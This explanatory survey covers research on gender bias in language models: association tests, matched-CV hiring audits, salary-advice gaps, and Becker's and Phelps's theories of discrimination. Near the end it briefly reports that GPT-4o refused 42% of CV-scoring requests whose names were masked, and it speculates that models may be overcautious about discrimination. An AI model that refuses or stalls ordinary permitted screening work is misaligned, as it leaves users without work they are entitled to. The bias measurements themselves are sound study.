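An association matters more if it affects what a model does. The published version of the study, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), therefore pairs each association test with a decision. For gender and career, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management. The model then decides who should lead which workshop. The score is the share of stereotyped answers, so 0.5 is neutral.

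All of the eight models except Llama 2 7B tended to assign weddings to Julia and management to Ben. Models also tended to choose men as leaders and to recommend science to them. Yet GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

GPT-4 seems to show more bias when it compares two people than when it considers one. When Bai and colleagues asked it about one student at a time, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science and 100% of the time that she should study humanities, a smaller difference than in the forced choice. An employer who asks a model to rank candidates against each other may therefore see more bias than one who asks it to assess each one separately.

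Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do an association task and a decision task in the same prompt to test whether associations predict decisions. Each one-point rise in the association score (the distance from no pattern to a complete stereotype) multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. That would raise a 50% probability of a biased decision to 73%.

This probably overstates the link, because a list that pairs Julia with "wedding" could make the model more likely to give her the wedding workshop later. Running the tasks separately would avoid this. Bai and colleagues combined them because studies of people correlate two scores from the same person, and a single conversation was the nearest equivalent. The figure also combines all the stereotypes, although the strength of the link differed between race, gender, religion and health.

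### A timed test without the clock

The IAT puts people under time pressure so that they cannot easily adjust their answers. Bai and colleagues' prompt has no time limit, and it openly asks the model to pair words. A person given the same list might pair "Julia" with "wedding" because he believes women care more about weddings, because he thinks the researcher expects it, or because he needs some way to divide up the words. Psychologists would hardly call that an implicit test. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly with human IAT scores, and say that their test does not show whether a model is conscious or unconscious of anything.

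The prompt also has no correct answers, unlike the IAT, where "office" belongs with "career" and bias shows up as slower responses or errors. "Office" doesn't belong with either Julia or Ben, so the score measures which name the model tends to pair it with.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, restored correct answers to the test. On each trial, the model is given one word and has to choose which of two category pairs it belongs to. In half of the trials, the pairs are, for example, "male + career" and "female + family". In the other half, they are "female + career" and "male + family". If associating men with careers and women with family interferes with the model's choices, it should make more mistakes with the "female + career" and "male + family" pairs.

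They analysed the answers in two stages. The first estimates how likely a model is to give a valid answer at all, because counting refusals as mistakes could create or hide a bias. The second estimates the probability of a correct answer among the valid ones. The measure of interference is the drop in that probability when the pairs go against the stereotype. Valid answers made up more than 98% by the first model's estimate, so refusals hardly affected the results:

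| Model | Drop in accuracy, career and family | Drop in accuracy, science and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

Claude's two results and Gemini's result for careers were distinguishable from zero. Each half had only 80 words per topic, so Claude's 8.6 points amount to about seven extra mistakes, and Gemini's 1.7 points to one or two. Cohen and Kincaid conclude that interference depends on the model, but could not identify the cause. One possible cause is that they used default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro normally reason before answering, while Claude Sonnet 4 does not.

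This design resembles the IAT more than a list of words to pair up does, but it still doesn't time responses. With unlimited time, most adults would sort "office" correctly in both halves, including people with strong stereotypes. A capable model may do the same, so GPT-5's near-zero result is weak evidence that it doesn't associate men with careers. The association could still affect other tasks, for example by leading the model to put Ben in charge of the management workshop.

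### Beards and purses

Names signal religion, region and ethnicity as well as gender. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) used characteristics instead of names to indicate a person's group. They adapted BBQ, a widely used set of questions about short scenes that often lack the information needed to answer. In one example, about age, Person A has smooth skin, Person B has wrinkles, and both are trying to book a cab on Uber. The question is who was uncomfortable using the phone, and the correct answer is "unknown". For gender, the cues are a beard and chest hair for men, and a purse and earrings for women. The researchers kept only cues that human annotators consistently linked to the same group.

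The score for such questions is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of counter-stereotyped ones, divided by the total number of answers. If a model answers "unknown" 60 times out of 100, follows the stereotype 30 times and goes against it 10 times, it scores (30 − 10)/100 = 0.20.

Across the study's six characteristics (age, gender, region, religion, caste and social class), the eight open-weight models averaged 0.05 when the question named the group and 0.31 when a cue revealed it. The three closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, scored between 0.03 and 0.10 with cues. All three are small versions, so their developers' strongest models might score differently.

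Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the least affected characteristic, with several models close to zero. But three models had high scores (0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.32 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.31 for Qwen3-32B). Even if the other five open-weight models had scored zero, the average for gender would be 0.13, higher than the 0.11 reported for religion. Gender can only have the lowest average if some of the other models leaned against the stereotype. The average also doesn't show how much the models differed. The study has no comparable result for race, because annotators did not agree on any of the racial cues.

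The instructions may explain part of the gap between named groups and cues. The prompt for cues tells the model to answer from the "background characteristics and context", which could suggest that the beard or the wrinkles are relevant. When the characteristics were irrelevant, such as a blue pen, the open-weight models answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the format alone does not produce the bias. But a blue pen doesn't hint at any group, so the instructions could still encourage models to rely on cues that do. A fairer comparison would use the same instructions for named groups and for cues.

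### What reasoning changes

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones repeated Bai and colleagues' word test on 15 stereotypes, with and without this reasoning:

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

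The Claude comparison is the best evidence because it uses the same model with reasoning on and off. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so something else in their training could explain why their results differ.

Only three of the 15 stereotypes concern gender. The one about careers and families showed the second-largest reduction, roughly one standard deviation across the four comparisons combined. The stereotype about skin tone hardly changed. Apsel and Jones suggest that words such as "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, whereas "Ben" next to "career" is easy to recognise as a stereotype.

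They also tested associations that have nothing to do with social groups. For example, the word "cause" is neutral but tends to appear near words for bad things, such as "damage" and "illness". Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it does not seem to suppress word associations in general. More likely, reasoning lets some models detect that a prompt involves a stereotype and apply what they learned about stereotypes in post-training. If so, the improvement might not extend to reference letters, where the prompt contains fewer signs of a stereotype.

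Vedula and colleagues also told the models to think step by step. On gender questions with cues, nine of the 11 models then leaned against the stereotype. Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.38 to −0.04, and GPT-OSS-120B from 0.32 to −0.17. GPT-5 mini answered "unknown" 74% of the time and scored −0.26, so when it did choose a person, it almost always went against the stereotype. This is also a bias by the standard of equal treatment, because the scene still gave no reason to choose either person. Giving the models five examples of correct answers worked better and brought every model's gender score to between 0 and 0.04.

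Llama 3.3 70B changed a lot on these questions but not at all, on average, on the word test. One possible reason is that a question about two people has a correct answer, "unknown", which reasoning can help a model find, whereas there is no correct way to divide a list of words between Julia and Ben.

### What "implicit" means for a model

Lin and Li define implicit bias in language models as subtle, unconscious and automatic, which closely follows the psychology of people. None of these tests can show that a model is unconscious of something, and a prompt that asks for reasoning is hardly automatic. In practice, researchers use "implicit" for at least three other things:

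| Meaning | What researchers measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Indirectly cued | Answers when a name or characteristic signals gender and no label does | Vedula and colleagues |
| Not admitted when asked | Pairings or choices that conflict with the model's stated views | Bai and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| Present in internal representations | Distances between embeddings | The word-embedding association test; the warmth and competence axes of Schuster and colleagues |

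Cohen and Kincaid's interference fits none of these neatly. It is a drop in accuracy, which makes it the closest equivalent to what the IAT measures in people.

The second meaning is closest to the usual one in psychology, but it requires a fair comparison between a model's behavior and its stated views. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models fill in the blanks in sentences that paired two people or groups with two attributes, such as career and family. They then asked the same models how much they agreed with the completed stereotype. The models often produced stereotyped pairings but seldom endorsed them. In tests on the Llama family, post-training reduced endorsement of the stereotypes but left the rate of stereotyped pairings about the same.

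Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A model that always picked one man and one woman, in random order, would produce the stereotype half the time, while a model that answered "neutral" to every statement would score zero for agreement. Even an unbiased model would therefore be likely to produce some stereotyped pairings, so it is safer to compare the pairings with chance than with the level of agreement.

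Measures based on these different meanings can also give different results for the same stereotype. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.36 between the scores of individual prompts and the corresponding embedding scores, although it rose to 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. They used embeddings from a separate OpenAI model because GPT-4's own are not public, so even the higher correlation provides little evidence about GPT-4's internal representations.

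Which meaning matters most depends on how the model is used. When an employer uses a model to sort job applications, associations with indirect cues to gender matter most, because applicants seldom state their gender but often reveal it through a first name or membership in a women's sports team.

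## Testing for unequal treatment with matched applications

Labour economists use correspondence audits to test whether employers treat women and men differently. They send employers matched applications from invented people, vary only a signal of gender or race, and compare how often each group hears back. An audit measures decisions directly, so researchers don't have to infer them from attitudes or associations. When researchers apply this method to language models, they find that most recent models slightly favour women when assessing job applications but suggest higher salaries for men.

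### What a randomly assigned name identifies

The best-known audit is about race. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They usually sent four CVs per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one CV had a typically Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a typically white one, such as Emily Walsh. CVs with white names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and CVs with Black names got one for every 15.

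Earlier methods could not rule out explanations other than discrimination. Employers know things about applicants that surveys do not record, so two groups that look equally qualified to a researcher may look different to an employer. Some economists had sent trained pairs of people to real interviews, but two people never match completely, and these testers knew what the study was about. In studies that use CVs, researchers assign the names at random. Strong and weak CVs are then equally likely to carry either kind of name, so any difference in callbacks is due to either the names or chance.

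The experiment measures the effect of the name on callbacks. It does not show why an employer preferred Emily or who would have got the job after an interview. It also holds the CV fixed, so it cannot detect discrimination that affected an applicant's record earlier in life.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method to study gender as well as race. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. On average, women and men were equally likely to hear back, but the average gap can be zero even when some companies discriminate against women and others against men. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Clothing shops, for example, tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men.

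### How to audit a model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied this design as closely as they could, with a language model in place of the employer. They took about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four candidate profiles for each, with schools, grades and previous jobs. Every profile appeared under four names: a Black woman's, a Black man's, a white woman's and a white man's. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one posting and one profile, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero, so the model gave its most probable answer. This produced 48,048 pairs of applications, each with one woman and one man, for each of 13 models.

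The gap is the share of men who get a "yes" minus the share of women who do. In matched pairs, it depends only on the pairs with two different answers:

$$\text{gap} = 100 \times \frac{b - c}{N}$$

where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the man gets a "yes", *c* is the number in which only the woman does, and *N* is the number of all pairs. A negative gap favours women.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs (the counts are invented):

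| | Woman gets "yes" | Woman gets "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Man gets "yes" | 460 | 20 |
| Man gets "no" | 40 | 480 |

The model accepts 48% of the men and 50% of the women, a gap of −2 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this gap, Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the difference between *b* and *c* with what would be expected if the model were equally likely to favor the man or the woman in each differing pair. The test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) = 19²/60, or about 6.0, and the *p* value is 0.014. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3.5 to −0.5 percentage points.

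If the 1,000 women and 1,000 men had been unrelated applicants, the same two percentages would give an interval from −6.4 to 2.4, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Matching makes the estimate more precise because differences between CVs cancel out. But pairs that share a posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also calculated intervals by resampling whole postings.

In other audits, researchers have asked models for a score, a choice between two candidates or a salary. The outcome they use affects which gender comes out ahead.

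### Judging one application at a time

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random, so women's and men's CVs matched on average and not one by one. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men, but the size of the difference depended on race:

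| Group | Score compared with white men |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 |
| White women | +0.22 |
| Black men | −0.30 |

The gap between women and men was 0.22 points among white applicants and 0.68 among Black applicants, mainly because Black men scored lowest. An audit that reported only the average for each gender would miss this difference. Sociologists study such combinations of race and gender as intersectionality.

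A difference of half a point out of 100 can matter near a cut-off. If an employer interviewed everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would pass. White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to pass than comparable white men, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports results for four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

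Gao and colleagues asked for a "yes" or "no" instead of a score. These are the results for six of their 13 models:

| Model | Share of "yes" answers | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) | 4.3% |
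| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | −0.03 (−0.29 to 0.22) | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81% | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) | 7.1% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly favoured men. Ten models favoured women, mostly by less than one point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4 mini still gave the two people in a pair different answers 7% of the time. In those pairs, the name or slight instability in the model's answers decided the outcome, but without consistently helping either gender.

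A gap in percentage points also has to be compared with the share of "yes" answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about 10% of women and 8% of men, so a gap of 1.92 points made women roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training moved models from favouring men to favouring women, and later towards neutrality. This is possible, but the evidence that older models favoured men is weak. Only one of the 13 models dates from 2023, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher than men.

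### Choosing between two candidates

Gender has a larger effect when a model has to choose between a woman and a man. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Each model received every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women by a statistically significant margin.

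Because the names are swapped between the two CVs, a model that always picks the better CV, or always picks the first one, will choose the woman once and the man once. Only a model that chooses based on the name will choose the same gender both times. The 13.8-point difference between women's and men's shares (56.9 − 43.1) therefore means that the share of pairs in which models chose the woman both times was 13.8 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the man both times.

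When Rozado had the models rate the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the difference nearly disappeared. Women's ratings were 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference. One likely reason is that a model can give two candidates the same rating, but when it has to choose one, even a very weak preference determines the choice. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 showed more bias when it compared two people than when it considered one.

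Choices within pairs are therefore good for detecting a preference but poor for estimating how much it matters when an employer scores applicants separately. The CVs were also closely matched. Gender would probably decide fewer cases among applicants with very different qualifications, though Rozado points out that finalists for a job are often closely matched. Another limitation is that language models wrote all the CVs and job descriptions.

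The order of the CVs had a larger effect than gender. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, 27 percentage points more often than the second. Rozado's design cancels out this effect, but it would remain for an employer who shows a model each pair only once.

Order matters even more in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, a study of 332,044 job postings from an Indian government website. The prompt contained no CVs or names. It gave six small open models the text of a posting and asked whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were equally qualified, should get an interview. The researchers then repeated the test with the order of the titles reversed:

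| Model | Women chosen, original order | Women chosen, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

The callback rates in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi do not support their conclusion that most models tend to favour men. With the titles in their original order, three models favoured men and three favoured women. Averaged over both orders, only Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 favoured men. Ministral almost always chose whichever title came first, so it looks extremely biased against women in one order and against men in the other.

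The question also resembles real recruitment less than the other audits do, because "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" have no qualifications to compare. A model can only use the posting, so its choice mainly shows which gender it associates with the job. However, about 2% of the advertisements mentioned only men or only women, which the researchers treated as a request for that gender. Llama 3.1 recommended the man for 87% of the postings that mentioned only men and the woman for 90% of those that mentioned only women.

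### Salary estimates and salary advice

Models that favor women in hiring often offer them lower pay. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, three separate questions about the same 120 CVs: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. The models generally rated women as more qualified than men and were about 14% more likely to hire them. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The pay gap across all industries combined was small, at under three cents per dollar.

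Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar gap with 2,484 CVs. They asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0–2.8% higher for the male version.

Part of this gap came from differences in wording between the two versions, beyond the name, title (such as "Mr.") and pronouns. One example described the woman as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the man as a "technical" professional and "technical lead". These are not strictly matched pairs, since an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more.

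Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 of the CVs and combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with each kind of wording. The wording associated with men raised the estimate in all eight cases (four models in two roles). The male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four of the eight, by 1.2–2.0%, and accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap in those four.

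People also ask models for advice about their own pay. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) analysed 86,000 responses to requests for help with negotiating a job offer. For the first 6,000, the candidate stated their gender, and the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men than for women of the same age and occupation. The other 80,000 came from four models that had to infer gender from a first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men, but the gap was about ten times as large for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) as for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594). Claude accounts for about two thirds of the average gap of $5,820, so the average is a poor estimate of the gap for a typical model.

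The models also ranked 25 things that a candidate could negotiate for, such as flexible hours or a relocation allowance. Remote work and parental leave had more than twice the odds of a higher ranking for women as for men. Share options, relocation and severance pay ranked higher for men. When 500 American adults rated how strongly they associated each item with caring for a family or with earning its income, their ratings correlated strongly with the models' gender differences (−0.71, where the sign only reflects the direction of the scales).

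The prompts did not mention children or preferences, so only the gender cue can explain why women and men got different advice, even though each piece of advice could be sensible on its own and many women do want parental leave. This bias is hard for users to notice, because a woman who gets a reasonable answer does not see what the model would have told a man. Born and colleagues did not test whether anyone follows the advice. If people do, a lower first salary could affect their pay for years, because raises are often a percentage of it.

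### Why the direction of the gap changes

Comparing the same models across several audits shows how much depends on the outcome. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score CVs in Japanese from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. Four of the models they or Gao and colleagues tested also appear in the salary study:

| Model | Interview decision, US (Gao and colleagues) | Score, Japanese CVs (Hoffstedde and colleagues) | Salary target, US (Born and colleagues) |
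|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Favours women | Favours men |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear gap | Favours women | Favours men |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | Not tested | Favours men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favours women | No clear gap | Favours men |

No model favours men in the first two columns, and all four favour men in the third. Calling a model biased for or against women therefore makes little sense without naming the task.

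One possible explanation is that the tasks invite different kinds of answers. Discrimination is an obvious risk when a model is asked to accept or reject a woman's application, and post-training may have made models careful about it, or even overcautious. A request for a salary figure looks more like a question about the market. Women earn less than men on average, so a model that draws on typical pay would give a lower figure for a woman than for a man with the same qualifications. No audit here has tested this explanation. Born and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the gap comes from the training text, post-training or something else.

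The way an application signals gender also affects the result. When Rozado added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Keita and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini estimated a higher salary for men when the wording differed along with the name. When the wording was the same, the estimate for the ordinary recruiter was 0.4% lower for men than for women, a difference that chance could explain.

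Different prompts can also lead to conflicting results for the same model. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes two earlier studies that used the same version of ChatGPT to screen CVs. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither. Prompt differences may also explain why GPT-3.5 favoured women in one large audit and men in another, although the two audits also used different CVs and measured different outcomes.

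The evidence that the country matters is weaker. Models favoured women in both the American and the Japanese hiring studies, even though women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan. However, Hoffstedde and colleagues converted Western-style CVs into a Japanese format, so they tested the language and layout more than Japanese careers. The Indian study gave different results, but it also used different models and a different question, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the country. Researchers would need to give the same models the same task in several countries to isolate the country's effect.

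### What names signal besides gender

A first name can also suggest race, age, education, income or citizenship. If the women's names in an audit sounded younger or more middle-class than the men's, the gap in callbacks would combine the effect of gender with those of age or class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this by using birth records to compare callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. They also asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not identify as Black.

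Keita and colleagues cite research in which the number of tokens in a name changed a language model's output, a difference a human recruiter would never notice. Using many names per gender reduces the influence of any single name, but it does not remove systematic differences between women's and men's names. In Japan, men's names tend to be longer. Hoffstedde and colleagues therefore adjusted for length, matched 12 pairs of names by how common they were, and gave every candidate the surname Sato.

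More explicit signals avoid some of these problems but introduce others. "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" reveal nothing about social class, but few applicants would describe themselves that way. "Mrs." also reveals that a woman is or has been married, which affected the salary gap for one of Keita and colleagues' five models. Listing pronouns can affect decisions regardless of the gender they indicate. When Rozado added them to only one of two CVs, models chose that candidate 53% of the time overall, and the pronouns improved the chances of both women and men. A fair test therefore compares "she/her" with "he/him" rather than with no pronouns.

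The obvious remedy for an employer is to remove names. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that this almost completely eliminated the gap, as expected in a matched audit, where the name is the only difference between applications. Telling the models to ignore gender had no meaningful effect. Real CVs contain other clues to gender, so removing names would be less effective in practice. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o also refused to answer 42% of the requests in which a marker replaced the name.

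### Repeating an audit at will

An employer might notice if the same CV arrived twice under different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer different CVs in different layouts, and relied on random assignment to balance out the differences over thousands of applications. A language model has no memory of earlier requests if each one starts a new conversation, so researchers can give it the same CV from Emily and from Greg. They can then reverse the order, remove the name or change a single word, and see how the response changes.

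Employers also limit how much data an audit can collect. Kline and colleagues sent each company at most 1,000 applications, eight for each of up to 125 jobs. Even in an experiment of that size, they could reliably identify only one company that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. Gao and colleagues had 96,096 answers from each model, enough to detect gaps of a fraction of a percentage point. An audit of a model also doesn't waste a recruiter's time or take an interview slot from a real applicant.

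More repetition makes the result more precise, but only for the prompt the researchers used. Gao and colleagues used one prompt for all 48,048 pairs, so their results cannot show what would have happened with another. An audit of employers has an advantage because it records what real recruiters did with applications they believed to be genuine, whereas an audit of a model usually leaves out the employer's own instructions, the other applicants and any person who reviews the model's choice.

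Researchers can also repeat a test only while the model is available. Keita and colleagues found a salary gap in GPT-3.5 but could not include the model in their later test of names and wording because OpenAI had retired it.

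## Explaining unequal treatment by taste, statistical inference or earlier disadvantage

An audit can show that a name changed a decision, but not why. Economists traditionally give two explanations. Employers may dislike hiring members of a group, or they may know too little about an applicant and rely on what they believe about the group. Neither explanation covers applicants whose records are worse because of earlier discrimination, which some economists now measure separately. The cause matters for the remedy because better information about applicants should help if employers are guessing, but it does not address dislike of the group.

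### Becker's taste and Phelps's guess

Gary Becker set out the first explanation, taste, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Employers with a "taste for discrimination" against women treat a woman's wage of *w* as if it were *w*(1 + *d*), where *d* is the strength of the taste. If the wage is $20 an hour and *d* is 0.1, they act as if a woman cost $22, so they turn down a woman whose work is worth $21 and lose a dollar an hour in profit. Because prejudice costs money, Becker expected competition from less prejudiced employers to weaken discrimination.

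In the early 1970s, Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow explained how employers without any such taste could still discriminate. A CV or a test is an imperfect signal of ability, so employers combine it with what they believe about the applicant's group. Phelps's formula is

$$\text{estimate} = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_g + \gamma s$$

where *μ<sub>g</sub>* is the average ability of group *g*, *s* is the signal and *γ* is the signal's reliability, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect).

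Suppose men average 60 and women 50, and Joseph and Kelly both score 70 on a test. If *γ* is 0.6, the employer's estimate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 70 = 66 for Joseph and 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62 for Kelly. If *γ* is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68. If the averages are right, the estimates are also right on average. But Kelly still loses points because of how other women perform, so economists count this as discrimination.

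Statistical inference can produce unequal treatment even when the group averages are the same. Suppose both groups average 60, but recruiters read men's CVs more accurately, so that *γ* is 0.9 for men and 0.6 for women. With a signal of 80, a man gets an estimate of 78 and a woman 72. With a signal of 40, he gets 42 and she gets 48. Recruiters therefore rate a woman lower than a man with the same signal when that signal is above average, and higher when it is below. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, use this kind of difference in accuracy to explain why American employers discriminate more in some jobs than in others.

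Arrow showed that beliefs about a group can also be self-fulfilling. If employers expect women to have little training and therefore don't reward those who have it, fewer women have a reason to train.

### Adding information as a test

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when the employer learns more. Suppose an employer relies on group averages and also deducts *c* points from every woman because of a taste. For a man and a woman with the same signal, the signal cancels out, which leaves

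$$\text{gap} = (1-\gamma)(\mu_{\text{men}} - \mu_{\text{women}}) + c$$

As the signal becomes more reliable, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays the same. With averages of 60 and 50, the gaps are:

| Reliability of the signal, *γ* | Gap without a taste | Gap with a taste of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 3 |

The test works for scores, but it can mislead when the outcome is a "yes" or "no". Suppose both groups average 60 and the employer deducts 3 points from women. If a man and a woman both have a signal of 70, he scores 66 and she scores 63 when *γ* is 0.6. When *γ* is 0.9, they score 69 and 66. If everyone with at least 64 points gets an interview, only the man gets one in the first case, but both do in the second. More information has removed the gap in interviews, although the employer's taste is as strong as before.

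*JobFair* (2024) applies the test to ten language models, using male, female and neutral versions of each CV and varying how much text the models saw. Seven of the ten models ranked men significantly lower in at least one industry. For eight of the ten, the researchers found no sign that the gap depended on the amount of text. By the economists' test, this suggests taste-based discrimination against men, although failing to detect a change is weaker evidence than showing that the gap is constant.

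Extra information about applicants can narrow a gap only if employers use it. Braun and colleagues sent American employers 36,880 applications from invented graduates with randomly assigned credentials. They compared white men with all other applicants, so their results combine gender with race. In jobs that employers can fill by checking verifiable criteria, a sales internship narrowed the gap in callbacks by 4.1 percentage points, and programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. Either was enough to close the original gap of about two points, although the estimates are imprecise. In jobs that depend more on subjective judgement, such as management, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. A gap that persists after employers receive more information therefore does not prove that they have a taste for discrimination.

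### Wrong beliefs about a group

Employers can apply Phelps's formula to false averages as easily as to true ones. If women and men both average 60, but an employer believes that women average 50, Joseph still gets 66 and Kelly 62. Economists call this inaccurate statistical discrimination. It is easy to mistake for a taste, because a researcher who knows that the groups are equally able can see no factual basis for the gap. To distinguish them, the researcher can tell the employer the true averages:

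| Cause of the gap | Effect of more information about the applicant | Effect of learning the true group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | None | None |
| Accurate beliefs | Gap shrinks | None |
| Inaccurate beliefs | Gap shrinks | Gap disappears if the true averages are equal |

Language models can also form such beliefs from their own experience. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago had models assign candidates to jobs, then told the models whether each hire had succeeded. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups and were all equally likely to succeed. The models still developed biases, and were more likely to do so than people who played the same game. They could not have learned these biases in training, because the groups did not exist.

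One-sided feedback is a likely cause. When people played, someone whose first Tufa doctor had failed was unlikely to choose another, so had little chance to discover that the failure was bad luck. A model that screened real applicants and received feedback only on those it selected could similarly misjudge women in a job where it had selected few of them.

### Whether a model can have a taste

By Becker's definition, employers have a taste for discrimination if they act as if hiring women cost extra, whatever they feel about women, so a model can have one too. Researchers could measure the strength of a model's taste by finding how much better a woman's CV must be for the model to rate her as highly as a man, and checking whether the difference stays the same as the CVs become more detailed.

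For people, though, a taste also explains why an employer would give up profit, and a model has no profit to give up. A fixed deduction or bonus in a model's scores could come from associations in the training text, or from post-training that rewarded favourable answers about women. Such post-training could explain *JobFair*'s results for men. It is therefore safer to say that a model's scores follow the pattern a taste would produce than to say that the model has a taste.

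Becker's prediction about competition is also harder to apply. An employer who relies on a biased model loses good candidates, as a prejudiced employer does, but may not know it. If competitors use the same model, they will tend to overlook the same people, so competition may do little to correct the bias.

Researchers can more easily investigate whether a model has beliefs about group averages. They can ask it for the averages, put its answers into Phelps's formula and check whether the results match its scores. If the model gives equal averages but scores Kelly lower than Joseph, its stated beliefs do not explain the gap. Statistical discrimination would still be possible, because the views models state are often inconsistent with how they perform other tasks.

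### Direct and systemic discrimination

Taste and statistical inference both concern how an evaluator responds to someone's group. Bohren, Hull and Imas use "direct discrimination" for the unequal treatment of people with identical records that results. Systemic discrimination is inequality that arises because equally qualified women and men have different records. Total discrimination is the sum of the two.

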